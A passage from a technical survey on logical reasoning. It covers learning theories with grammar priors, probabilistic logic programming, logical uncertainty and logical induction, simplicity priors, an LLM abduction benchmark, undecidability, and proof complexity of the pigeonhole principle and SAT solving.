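Children work out that some objects are magnets, although magnets may look like other pieces of metal. Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) built a program that does something similar in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*. One of their simulations has ten objects: three magnets, five magnetic objects that react to magnets but not to each other, and two objects that react to nothing. The program is given only which pairs interact, and 18 of the 45 pairs do.

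It could store the 18 interactions as separate facts. It could also invent two labels, f and g, and adopt three laws:

- X and Y interact if f(X) and f(Y).
- X and Y interact if f(X) and g(Y).
- X and Y interact if Y and X interact.

If f holds for the three magnets and g for the five magnetic objects, these laws and eight facts yield all 18 interactions. Under the closed-world reading, the other 27 pairs don't interact. The label f has no meaning at first and comes to mean "magnet" only through the laws it appears in, so the program has to find the laws and the labels together.

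The prior comes from a grammar that generates the laws one choice at a time: whether to add another law or stop, which predicate the law is about, and which conditions it has. The prior probability is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so every further law lowers it. As a simple example, suppose that the probability of stopping is 1/2 each time, and that each law above has a probability of 1/100 given that a law is added. The three laws together then have a prior of (1/200)³ × 1/2, or one in 16 million. The first law alone has a prior of one in 400, which is 40,000 times higher.

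With only the first law, the program can apply f to all eight magnets and magnetic objects. That predicts 28 interactions, ten of which never happen. The program treats its observations as random draws from the interactions that a theory predicts, so each observation has a probability of 1/28 under the one-law theory and 1/18 under the three-law theory. Each observation favours the larger theory by a factor of about 1.56. After 24 observations, the combined factor passes 40,000 and outweighs the prior. This calculation leaves out the probabilities of the labels and of mistaken observations. Ullman and colleagues found the same tendency when they varied the number of magnetic objects. With only one or two, the program mostly settled on the one-law theory. It reached the full theory more often as the number of false predictions from the one-law theory grew.

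The program searches with Metropolis-Hastings, as PWL does, but on two levels. An outer loop changes a random part of the laws, for example by adding or deleting a law, changing a condition or introducing a blank new label. For each proposed set of laws, an inner loop tries different assignments of labels to objects, and the best assignment it finds determines the score. Early in the search, the program often moves to a theory that scores worse than its current one, but the acceptance rule gets stricter over time.

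In 50 of 70 runs, the program found the three laws, or an equivalent set, within 1,600 steps. It usually reached the one-law theory, which groups magnets and magnetic objects together, before separating the two. A second simulation tested how categories inherit properties, for example that a canary can breathe because animals can. The program started with two simple linking laws and had to find two more. It found both in 52 of 60 runs and one of them in the other eight.

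These results depend heavily on the grammar's templates, which are ready-made shapes for laws. One is F(X, Y) ← F(X, Z) ∧ F(Z, Y). If F is "is a", this becomes the law that X is a Y if X is a Z and Z is a Y. For example, a canary is an animal if a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal. Ullman and colleagues report that the templates were crucial for learning in a reasonable time, and every law the program had to discover in the two simulations fits one of them. So the search can find the right laws in an infinite space, at least when someone has made laws of the right shape probable beforehand and the data are few and free of errors.

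### Uncertain facts under fixed laws

ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, keeps the laws fixed and assigns probabilities to the facts. Suppose a map shows three one-way roads. The road from a to b is open with probability 0.9, the road from b to c with probability 0.8, and the road from a to c with probability 0.5, all independently. Under the laws, a place is reachable if an open road leads there directly or to another place from which it is reachable. How probable is it that c is reachable from a?

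There are two proofs. One uses the direct road and works with probability 0.5. The other goes through b and works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adding the two would give 1.22, which is too large to be a probability. The sum is wrong because it counts twice the cases where both proofs work.

| Direct road | Route through b | Probability | Is c reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 | yes |
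| open | closed | 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 | yes |
| closed | open | 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 | yes |
| closed | closed | 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 | no |

The first three rows add up to 0.86. Each way of opening and closing the three roads gives a different theory, so ProbLog assigns probabilities to eight theories here. The answer is the total probability of the theories in which at least one proof works.

The calculation is this short only because the two proofs use different roads. Suppose no road runs directly from a to c, and c can be reached from b either directly, as before, or through a fourth place, d, by roads that are open with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. Both proofs now use the road from a to b. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.28 × 0.73, or about 0.796. The correct value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.774, because both proofs fail if the road from a to b is closed.

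The general formula for overlapping proofs adds the probabilities of the single proofs, subtracts those of all pairs, adds those of all triples, and so on. Two proofs need three terms, 20 proofs need more than a million, and some of the ProofWriter questions have thousands of proofs. Programs can save work by compiling the proofs into a diagram that branches on each uncertain fact, so that proofs with a common part share the calculation. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The alternative is to estimate the probability by sampling.

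A programmer can also make a law uncertain by adding an uncertain fact as a condition. But someone has to write the law first, because ProbLog's basic calculation, unlike PWL or the search for the laws of magnetism, weighs listed possibilities and does not invent new ones. It also assumes that the facts are independent. If one flood could close two of the roads, 0.86 would be the wrong answer, even though every step of the calculation was right.

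### When the axioms are known but their consequences are not

The axioms of arithmetic settle whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who accepts the axioms but hasn't done the calculation might sensibly give this a probability of 10%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use this example to show that the ordinary laws of probability forbid such an answer.

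Haim Gaifman first formalized the relevant laws, called coherence, for logical sentences in 1964. A provable sentence has probability 1 and a refutable one has probability 0. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. For any two sentences, P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). If the digit really is a 7, then arithmetic alone implies that it is, so the claim must have probability 1. A coherent reasoner therefore already knows every consequence of its axioms, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience.

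When the axioms leave a claim open, coherence usually limits its probability to a range instead of fixing one value. Suppose a system gives 0.7 to "Fae is a cat" and 0.9 to "If Fae is a cat, she is a carnivore". The conditional is false only if Fae is a cat and not a carnivore, so that case has probability 0.1, which leaves 0.6 for Fae being a carnivorous cat. In the remaining 0.3 Fae is not a cat and may or may not be a carnivore, so the probability that she is a carnivore can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) selects one value by using the assignment that departs least from a prior, measured by relative entropy. If the prior treats the four combinations of cat and carnivore as equally probable, the 0.3 splits evenly and the probability that Fae is a carnivore is 0.75.

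### Theories that grow at random

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski defined a complete set of coherent probabilities through an endless random process. Each step generates a random sentence from a grammar and adds it to the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually enters the theory.

In a small example, the starting axiom is that Fae is a cat, and the grammar can produce only four sentences. Each draw produces "Fae is striped" with a probability of 50%, "Fae is not striped" with 30%, "Every cat is striped" with 10%, and "Not every cat is striped" with 10%.

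| First sentence drawn | Chance | Fae ends up striped | Every cat ends up striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is striped | 50% | certain | 1/2 |
| Fae is not striped | 30% | impossible | impossible |
| Every cat is striped | 10% | certain | certain |
| Not every cat is striped | 10% | 5/8 | impossible |
| Overall | | 66.25% | 35% |

Without the two general sentences, Fae would be striped with probability 50/80, or 62.5%. The link to the general rule raises this probability a little. The rule is less probable than the single case it implies, as coherence requires. Demski proves that the full process always gives coherent probabilities. For instance, a provable sentence can't contradict anything in a consistent theory, so the process never discards it and eventually draws it.

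The process favours short theories because the grammar produces short sentences more often. In Hahn's restatement, the probability of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2^(−length), so a sentence ten symbols longer is about a thousand times less likely. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a later post, describes a version that draws programs instead of sentences, and a short program can output an infinite list of axioms.

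Nobody can run the original process exactly, since no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski gives a program that approximates it. To estimate the probability of A, the program runs repeated rounds, drawing sentences in each until either A or its negation appears. It searches for contradictions for one unit of time per sentence in the first round, two in the second, and so on, and removes a sentence when it finds a contradiction. The share of rounds that end with A approaches the probability of A, but the proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

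Before it gets there, the approximation treats a theorem like an open question if its proof is too long to find, so evidence can still raise or lower the theorem's probability. That is closer to how people reason. Demski repeats Gaifman's example of the mathematician Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. The claim was disproved in 1903, so it had contradicted his other beliefs about arithmetic without his knowing.

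Some priors also let whoever chooses which proofs the system sees manipulate its probabilities. That person could push the probability of an open question as high or as low as they like by showing the system a well-chosen sequence of true theorems. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that prevents this. It draws sentences one at a time, and as long as a sentence is undecided, either it or its negation might be drawn next. This keeps the sentence's probability away from both 0 and 1.

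### Learning general laws from instances

A weakness of Demski's prior for induction is that the probability of a general claim need not approach 1 as one instance after another turns out true.

Bayes' theorem shows what is missing. A general claim implies all its instances, so its probability after the first n of them have come out true is

P(claim | first n instances) = P(claim) / P(first n instances).

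Suppose a universal claim, such as "all cats are striped", has a prior of 1%. The probability that its first n instances are all true falls as n grows. If it falls towards 1%, the probability of the claim given those instances rises towards 100%. If it levels off at 4%, the probability of the claim never exceeds 25%, however many instances follow. It can level off above 1% because first-order logic allows objects that have no name, so every named cat could be striped while some nameless cat is not.

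Hutter and colleagues therefore combine two requirements. The first, proposed by Gaifman, is that the probability of a general claim must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true. The second is that a claim must have a probability above zero if it could be true in a world where every object has a name, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. They prove that priors with both properties exist, and that a system with such a prior can become convinced of every general law that holds in its world. However, sentences that are true only in worlds with nameless objects get probability zero, even though they are consistent.

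Priors of this kind can't be computed, even approximately. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute this to a result by Will Sawin and Demski, which came out of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes the trade-off they found between two forms of mathematical claim. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" has the first form, because a computer can check each instance. "Above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2" has the second, because each instance requires an open-ended search. Under some plausible further conditions, a computable method that becomes certain of true claims of the first form will come to disbelieve true claims of the second. A system that has to run on a computer therefore can't meet all of Hutter and colleagues' requirements.

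### Probabilities as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues drop the demand that the probabilities be coherent at every moment and ask for steady improvement instead. They treat a probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. Meanwhile a slow theorem prover keeps publishing new theorems. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from them. ("Efficiently computable" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

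Suppose a program outputs a single number for each input, and nobody has yet run it on the input 7. The claims that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 can't both be true. If a share in each claim costs 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and later pay out at most $1, for a safe profit of at least 20 cents. If the same mispricing recurs for the inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, the profit grows without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the prices must come to reflect the conflict between the two claims before anyone has computed the outputs. A trader could also profit if shares in the claim that a given digit of π is 7 stayed at 30 cents for late digits. The prices for these digits therefore approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient method can predict the digits.

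Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties from this one criterion. The prices are coherent in the limit, and they become accurate about the system's own current prices without paradoxes of self-reference. Unlike the priors of Hutter and colleagues, a logical inductor can be computed. The published algorithm combines more and more trading strategies and each day searches for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing.

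The guarantees mostly concern what happens eventually, and the bounds on how long it takes are poor. The algorithm wastes computing time and has no way of choosing which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Can a reader see where a number comes from?

In the ProbLog example, a reader can trace the probability of 0.86 back to two proofs and three numbers, and can see that a safer direct road would raise it. With a grammar prior, a reader can multiply the probabilities of the choices that produce each of two theories and confirm that one theory is 40,000 times more probable than the other. But neither the reader nor the program can confirm that the search hasn't missed a better theory.

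Demski's approximation offers a weaker kind of explanation. It can store the random theories it drew, so a reader could inspect those that contain a sentence and those that contain its negation. But the probability comes only from counting the theories in each group, so no single theory explains it. A logical inductor explains even less. Its price for a sentence balances the demands of many trading programs, most of which are unrelated to the sentence, and it comes with no proof or list of reasons. A prior that can't be computed doesn't give a reader a number to examine.

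The methods that are easiest to follow are easy partly because they leave out hard problems. ProbLog assumes that someone has supplied the laws and the probabilities of the facts, and that the consequences can be computed given enough time. Logical induction addresses the case where there isn't enough time to compute them.

### Simple in which language?

Every prior that favours short theories depends on the language the theories are written in, so one objection is that "simpler" just means "easier to say in the language somebody picked". "All rodents are mammals" is one short axiom because English has the word "rodent". A language with words only for rats, squirrels and other species would need a separate axiom for each. In the program of Ullman and colleagues, the law about canaries and birds counts as simple because the grammar has a template for it. Anyone could make any theory the shortest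 by adding a one-letter symbol for it to the language.

The usual reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If one language can define the vocabulary of another in 20 bits, the priors they give any theory differ by a factor of at most 2²⁰ or so, about a million. Twenty observations, each twice as probable under the better theory, are enough to offset that factor. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every program able to generate the observations and gives shorter programs more weight. This prior depends on the choice of programming language, but the predictions made with different languages converge as observations accumulate.

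This reply is weaker than it looks, because Solomonoff's prior can't be computed and different computable approximations to it do not always converge with each other, so a working system may lose the guarantee. The definitions might also take thousands of bits, and there may be little data. PWL, for example, has to choose between theories after reading a handful of sentences, long before convergence could help.

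Another reply is to let the language improve with use. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a learner could notice that a law such as the one about canaries works well and keep its form, without the particular words, as a new template. Finding the template would be hard, but the learner could then reuse it easily in every later domain. Their program doesn't do this, and a learner that did would still need a language to start with. One can also accept the dependence and treat the language as an assumption, like an axiom. A critic can then change the language, run the system again and see whether the conclusions still hold. This makes the bias explicit, which is harder to do with a trained network, but it doesn't show that simple theories are more likely to be true.

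People seem to agree somewhat about which explanations are simple. Sun and Saparov gave three annotators with graduate degrees 100 reasoning problems, each with three candidate explanations, and asked which one explained the observations best and most concisely. A score based on how often the proofs use each hypothesis agreed with the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and 33% for guessing. This supports scoring a hypothesis by how often the proofs use it rather than by its length, although the problems used a language in which every axiom has one of a few fixed forms. In a richer language, one could join two axioms with "and" and count them as one.

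### Do language models prefer simple theories?

A language model has no written prior to inspect, so any preference for simplicity has to be detected from its answers. Sun and Saparov's benchmark, INABHYD, tests for this preference with the hidden-axiom puzzles mentioned earlier. A program generates a tree of invented categories, gives them properties and members, and hides some of the axioms. It then generates about three observations for each hidden axiom. The height of the tree is its number of levels, including the top category.

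In one puzzle with a tree of height 2, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The hidden axiom is that dalpists are rainy. A model could also explain all three observations by answering that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy, but each of these hypotheses is used only once.

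Sun and Saparov grade the answers in three ways. Weak accuracy measures only whether the hypotheses explain all the observations, while strong accuracy measures whether they are exactly the hidden axioms. Quality is the score introduced earlier, which compares how often the proofs use each hypothesis with the average for the hidden axioms. It is zero if any observation remains unexplained. The answer with three hypotheses passes on weak accuracy but fails on strong accuracy, and its quality is 1/3.

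The wasteful answer in the earlier example, with a quality of 0.67, is less extreme. The hidden axioms are "Fae is a tiger", "All mammals are hairy" and "All rodents are mammals". The wasteful answer keeps the first two. It replaces the rule about rodents with one about rats, used twice, and one about squirrels, used once. It also adds an unnecessary rule that all cats are hairy, used once.

With several axioms missing, every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% accuracy on trees of height 1 to below 50% on trees of height 2. With 100 puzzles per setting, the margin of error is about ten percentage points at most, so chance can't explain a drop of this size. Between those heights, the average number of hidden axioms rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, while the number of stated axioms rose from 9 to 14. Sun and Saparov attribute the drop to the combination of several unknowns and a deeper tree.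 On trees of height 4, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

GPT-5.4 and o3 still outperformed Llama 3 70B on all three measures at every tree height. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on shallow trees, but their strong accuracy was notably lower with every style of prompt. Rewording the puzzles in more natural English made little difference, which suggests that the puzzles are hard because of the reasoning rather than the unfamiliar phrasing.

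Eight solved examples with trees of the same height improved strong accuracy and quality on the deeper trees, while eight easy examples made little difference. Sun and Saparov also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles of this kind. Its strong accuracy rose by 11.0% on trees of height 1, but by only 1.5% on trees of height 4.

The published prompts ask the models to explain all the observations, but not to use the fewest or most general hypotheses. Part of the gap between weak and strong accuracy may therefore come from models that could have found the simplest theory but weren't asked for it. Testing the models with prompts that explicitly ask for the simplest theory would distinguish this from an inability to find it.

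## How hard is it to find a proof?

A program checks the proof about Fae by making one comparison per line. If every line names the lines it follows from, a proof ten times as long takes roughly ten times as long to check. The time it takes to find a proof depends on how many candidates the program has to try. If two steps are possible at every point, there are about a million sequences of 20 steps and about a trillion of 40, although a 40-step proof takes only about twice as long to check as a 20-step one.

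In first-order logic, the choice is often even wider. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) compares proof search with chess and Go. Those games have a huge but finite number of positions, whereas a formula that begins with "for every x" may apply to infinitely many things.

### A question no program can always answer

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, or equivalently, provable. Church and Turing independently showed in 1936 that no such method exists. *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936) extended to first-order logic a result Church had already obtained for systems that contain some arithmetic. *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) turned the question into one about machines. Both results assume that a "method" is something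 a computer program could carry out, which few people dispute.

For each computing machine M, Turing constructed a formula that describes M's instructions and asserts that M will at some point print a 0. If M does print a 0, the formula has a proof, which follows the machine from one state to the next until the 0 appears. Conversely, if the formula has a proof, M really does print a 0, because the rules of logic are sound. So a program that could decide which formulas are provable could also predict whether any given machine will ever print a 0. But no program can do that. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies this predictor to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. (The published proof contained some formal errors, which Paul Bernays pointed out and Turing corrected.)

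Provability in first-order logic is undecidable but still semi-decidable, which means that some program stops and outputs "yes" for every provable formula but may run forever on the others. Turing described a program that treats each proof as a sequence of choices, numbers the sequences, and goes through them in order, so it eventually reaches a proof if one exists. But if it has run for a year without finding one, nobody can tell from this whether it will find a proof in the next minute or never. If a program could calculate, from the length of a provable formula, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, the search could stop at that limit and output "no", and provability would be decidable. So for any limit that a program can calculate in this way, some provable formulas have only longer proofs.

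The small theory about Fae causes no such trouble. A program soon derives everything the theory implies about her and can report that it doesn't imply she is striped. But suppose someone adds the axiom that every cat's mother is a cat. The program can now derive that Fae's mother is a cat, then that her grandmother is a cat, and so on without end. It still doesn't follow that Fae is striped, because there could be a world of cats without stripes. Logic even allows a world with a single stripeless cat who is her own mother. A program can search for such counterexamples while it searches for a proof. For some unprovable formulas, however, every counterexample is an infinite world, so a search through finite worlds never finds one.

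Kurt Gödel had proved a different result in 1931, that some formulas in the system of *Principia Mathematica* can be neither proved nor disproved. Turing noted that if there were no such formulas, his program would settle every question, because it would eventually reach either the formula or its negation. The difficulty therefore lies in answering "unknown", which the open-world reading requires whenever a theory neither proves nor disproves a claim.

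Undecidability means that no single program can decide every formula of first-order logic. It doesn't show that any particular formula can't be decided, and decision programs do exist for large parts of the logic.

### Does every tautology have a short proof?

Propositional logic has no quantifiers. Its formulas join whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", so a program can always decide them by trying every combination of true and false. With 110 basic statements there are about 10³³ combinations, so the method is impractical for all but small formulas.

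A tautology is a formula that is true for every combination of truth values of its variables. One combination that makes a formula false is enough to show that it is not a tautology, and anyone can check this quickly. Showing that a formula is a tautology takes a proof, which may be enormous. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) asked whether some proof system has a short proof for every tautology. They define a proof system as any format in which every tautology has a proof, no other formula does, and a program can check a proof in time polynomial in the proof's length, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. A proof is short if its length is polynomial in the length of the tautology.

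They proved that such a system exists if and only if NP equals coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" does. The question of whether a formula is a tautology belongs to coNP, because a combination of truth values that makes the formula false is evidence for "no". If every tautology had a short proof, that proof would be evidence for "yes", so the question would also belong to NP. Every other question in coNP can be translated into a question about tautologies, so the two classes would be the same.

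Nobody knows whether any proof system has short proofs for all tautologies. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system does, but their theorem doesn't show this for any system. The theorem also concerns only whether short proofs exist. If NP equalled coNP, they would exist, but finding them might still take exponential time.

If P = NP, short proofs would be easy to find. P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. Cook and Reckhow point out that a program could then quickly determine whether a statement of set theory has a proof of at most n symbols. This wouldn't contradict the 1936 undecidability results, because the program would only consider proofs up to a length chosen in advance.

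### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

Eleven pigeons can't fit into ten holes if each hole has room for only one. A person sees this by counting. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) uses the standard encoding of the problem for a solver, which has 110 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. A variable is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to be in some hole. Another 550 prevent two pigeons from sharing a hole, with one clause for each of the 55 pairs of pigeons in each hole. The 561 clauses can't all be true, and the solver's task is to derive a contradiction from them.

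Resolution, Robinson's rule for combining two clauses into a new one, can prove that eleven pigeons don't fit in ten holes with one pigeon per hole. But every line of a resolution proof is a list of alternatives about particular pigeons in particular holes. Resolution has no compact way to write "at most ten pigeons have a place", so the proof has to work through a great many arrangements.

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the number of pigeons bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas. Grosof and colleagues call this bound exponential, while Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call it superpolynomial and credit later authors with exponential bounds. The descriptions may differ partly because proof length can be compared with either the number of holes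 or the length of the formula. With n holes, the formula's length is proportional to about n³, so a bound that is exponential in n is exponential only in the cube root of the formula's length.

The theorem describes how proof length grows, so it doesn't settle the case of eleven pigeons, and it applies only to resolution. Adding pigeons makes the contradiction more obvious to a person, but it doesn't shorten resolution proofs enough to avoid rapid growth. Raz's *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* reports that for n holes and any number of pigeons, the proof length grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of n^(1/3).

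Some stronger systems have the same weakness. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026), a preprint from September, shows this for resolution over parities, whose lines can also state that an odd or even number of certain variables are true. It uses a version of the problem that numbers the holes in binary. With eight holes, three bits give each pigeon's position, so nine pigeons need only 27 variables. The shortest proofs still grow at least exponentially in n/(log n)².

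### How a definition shortens the proof

In 1976 Stephen Cook published a short proof of the pigeonhole principle in a system that allows new definitions. Suppose eleven pigeons could fit into ten holes, one to a hole. We can remove pigeon 11 and hole 10, and if another pigeon was in hole 10, we can move it to the hole that pigeon 11 left. Ten pigeons would then fit into nine holes, one to a hole. After eight more rounds, two pigeons would have to fit into one hole under the same rule, which is impossible.

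To describe the new arrangement, the proof introduces a new variable x′ for each remaining pigeon p and hole h:

x′(p, h) ↔ x(p, h) ∨ (x(11, h) ∧ x(p, 10)).

The new variable for pigeon p and hole h is true if p was already in h, or if pigeon 11 was in h and p was in hole 10. The first round defines 10 × 9 = 90 such variables and then derives the same kinds of clauses for them as in the original problem. Resolution with such definitions is called extended resolution.

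Grosof and colleagues made the proof shorter by adding another kind of variable, which is true if none of a small group of pigeons is in a given hole. In the later rounds, the proof then no longer needs a clause for every pair of pigeons. The table gives the number of clauses each proof adds, calculated from their formulas.

| Holes | Cook's proof | Proof by Grosof and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
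| 20 | 49,420 | 18,307 |
| 100 | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 |

They also ran two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, which essentially search only for resolution proofs of these formulas. For up to seven holes, the shortest known proof is a trimmed one from CaDiCaL. But the solvers' proofs grow exponentially, and beyond ten holes they are far longer than either proof in the table. The proofs in the table are shorter because of their definitions, which people devised by hand.

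Definitions keep formulas short, much as lemmas save steps. A lemma is a result that one proves once and then cites. Suppose that each lemma in a chain of 21 uses the previous one twice. A proof written as a list contains the first lemma once, but a proof written as a tree, which repeats the derivation at every use, contains it more than a million times. Cook and Reckhow show what happens to the pigeonhole argument in an ordinary textbook system without definitions. The number of lines still grows only as n⁴, but each round replaces a variable with a formula that contains three. After nine rounds, one variable has become a formula with 3⁹ = 19,683 occurrences of variables. (Later work found proofs of polynomial length without definitions, so this blow-up is avoidable.)

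A proof in a language with numbers is closer to what a person does. If each line can be an inequality, we can write eleven lines for the condition that each pigeon is in at least one hole, and adding them gives a total of at least 11 placements. Ten more lines for the condition that each hole holds at most one pigeon give a total of at most 10, which is a contradiction. In a language with functions and mathematical induction, we can prove the principle for every number of pigeons at once, so the proof for a million pigeons is no longer than the proof for eleven.

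A proof with fewer lines may take more work to check. Grosof and colleagues use DRAT, the standard proof format for solvers, which lets a proof list a clause without the chain of small inferences that justifies it, so the checker has to reconstruct that chain. For 71 holes, where their proof has about 873,000 clauses, this took more than ten minutes. Another program can convert the proof into a format that spells out the chains, and formally verified checkers can then process it efficiently.

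### Short proofs that are hard to find

A formula may have a short resolution proof that no efficient program can reliably find. Atserias and Müller (2019) showed in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that finding a resolution refutation is NP-hard, even if it is allowed to be polynomially longer than the shortest one. So unless P = NP, no program can find a refutation of every contradictory formula in time polynomial in the size of the formula plus the length of its shortest refutation.

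Atserias and Müller start from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a formula F with at most three alternatives per clause is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. They translate F into another formula, G, which is roughly the statement that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length.

- If F is satisfiable, the assertion is false and has a short refutation. Take a combination that makes F true and go through the supposed refutation line by line. Every line must contain an alternative that is true in this combination, but the last line, the contradiction, contains no alternatives at all.
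- If F is not satisfiable, G has no short refutation. Any refutation it does have is longer than 2 to the power of roughly the square root of G's size.

A program that always found nearly shortest refutations would therefore reveal whether F is satisfiable.

This does not rule out methods that are slow but still much faster than brute force. For formulas with n variables and at most three alternatives per clause, a known algorithm takes roughly 2^√n steps if a reasonably short refutation exists. With 10,000 variables, the exponent is about 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring smaller terms.

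Moving to a stronger system doesn't make the search easy. According to Atserias and Müller, Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák had already shown that, if RSA encryption is secure, no efficient program finds nearly shortest proofs in textbook systems with definitions. Definitions can make a proof much shorter, but a program has to find the useful ones among all those it could write down.

### What a language can express, and what it costs

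Restricting the language also makes search easier. In a propositional Horn clause, any number of conditions lead to at most one conclusion. For each rule, a program counts the conditions it hasn't derived yet. Whenever it derives a fact, it lowers the count of every rule with that fact as a condition, and when a count reaches zero, it derives the rule's conclusion. It handles each condition at most once, so the total time is proportional to the length of the theory.

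This works because the program never has to check alternatives. If a theory also states that the bulb or the fuse has blown, the program may have to check both cases, and 20 such independent statements produce about a million combinations. The table lists the languages from least to most expressive. Each language after the first can express the sentence in the final column of the row above.

| Language | Worst-case cost of deciding whether a conclusion follows | Can express | Cannot express |
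|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional Horn clauses | linear time | "If the switch is on and the battery is charged, the lamp is lit." | "The bulb or the fuse has blown." |
| Full propositional logic | exponential time with every known method | "The bulb or the fuse has blown." | "Every cat has a parent that is a cat." |
| Description logics | polynomial time for the simplest, exponential or worse for richer ones | "Every cat has a parent that is a cat." | "Anyone who employs a person she admires is lucky." |
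| First-order logic | semi-decidable | "Anyone who employs a person she admires is lucky." | "Some critics admire only one another." |
| Higher-order logic | not even semi-decidable on the standard reading | "Some critics admire only one another." | "Alex is fairly tall", unless someone fixes a height |

Description logics are languages for classes and the relations between their members, and are often used for medical vocabularies. Most of them can't express that someone employs and admires the same person, although a few extensions can. The sentence about critics is about a group, but first-order logic has variables only for individuals. On the standard reading of higher-order logic, no set of rules that a program can apply is both sound and complete. Checking a higher-order proof is still easy, but searching for one can become unmanageable, as it did for the conventional provers on FictionalGeoQA.

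Small changes in grammar can make proofs much harder to find. A program can reason efficiently with sentences such as "No cat is a dog" and "Every student admires some teacher". If the language also allows negated nouns, as in "Every non-student admires some teacher", reasoning takes exponential time in the worst case. Similarly, first-order logic is decidable if formulas use only two variables, but not if they use three. Three variables are needed to state, for instance, that if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z.

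### Why solvers often succeed anyway

Engineers use SAT solvers to find out whether a chip or a program can reach a faulty state, and modern solvers often solve formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. Most solvers are based on resolution, so the pigeonhole results apply to them. In *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, Nordström (2015) surveys the connection between proof systems and conflict-driven clause learning, the solvers' main method.

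In this method, the solver guesses that some variable is true or false and works out what else must follow. Suppose the clauses include "not a, or b", "not a, or c" and "not b, or not c". If the solver guesses that a is true, then b and c must also be true, which violates the last clause. The solver resolves the three clauses into a new one, "not a", keeps it, and never guesses that a is true again. In a large formula, one learned clause can rule out a vast number of combinations. Each learned clause follows by resolution, so a run that ends in a contradiction also produces a resolution proof. This means that however well the solver guesses, it needs at least as many steps on a pigeonhole formula as the shortest resolution proof does.

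Industrial formulas tend to have a structure that pigeonhole formulas lack. Each part of a chip connects to only a few others, so a handful of guesses may determine most of the remaining variables, and a conflict often involves only a small part of the formula. This is at best a partial explanation, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which formulas will be easy. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The formula for 21 pigeons and 20 holes has only 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, but it can take a solver of this kind longer than an industrial formula with a million variables.

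When a formula is hard, its author can sometimes reword it. Grosof and colleagues gave the two solvers their more economical encoding of the pigeonhole problem, and the proofs became shorter but still grew exponentially. Changing the proof system helped more. They cite specialized programs that find pigeonhole proofs automatically, and in tests the lengths of these proofs grew only as about n³. One of these programs works with diagrams instead of clauses, and its proofs contain so much overhead that they are shorter than Cook's only at 128 holes or more.

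Worst-case theorems also set a stricter standard than most users need. An engineer can accept a proof far longer than the shortest one, or a solver that gives up on some formulas after an hour. Whether a program finds an acceptable proof in time then depends heavily on the order in which it tries its options. Programmers can set this order by hand, or a program can learn it from earlier proofs.

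## How do trained models make proof search faster, and how far does that reach?

Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a search has 30 possible steps to choose from at each point. There are 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, ten-step sequences, and a program that tests a million per second needs almost 19 years to try them all. A trained model can shrink the search by ranking the 30 steps by how likely each is to belong to a proof. If the program follows only the top two at each point, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences remain.

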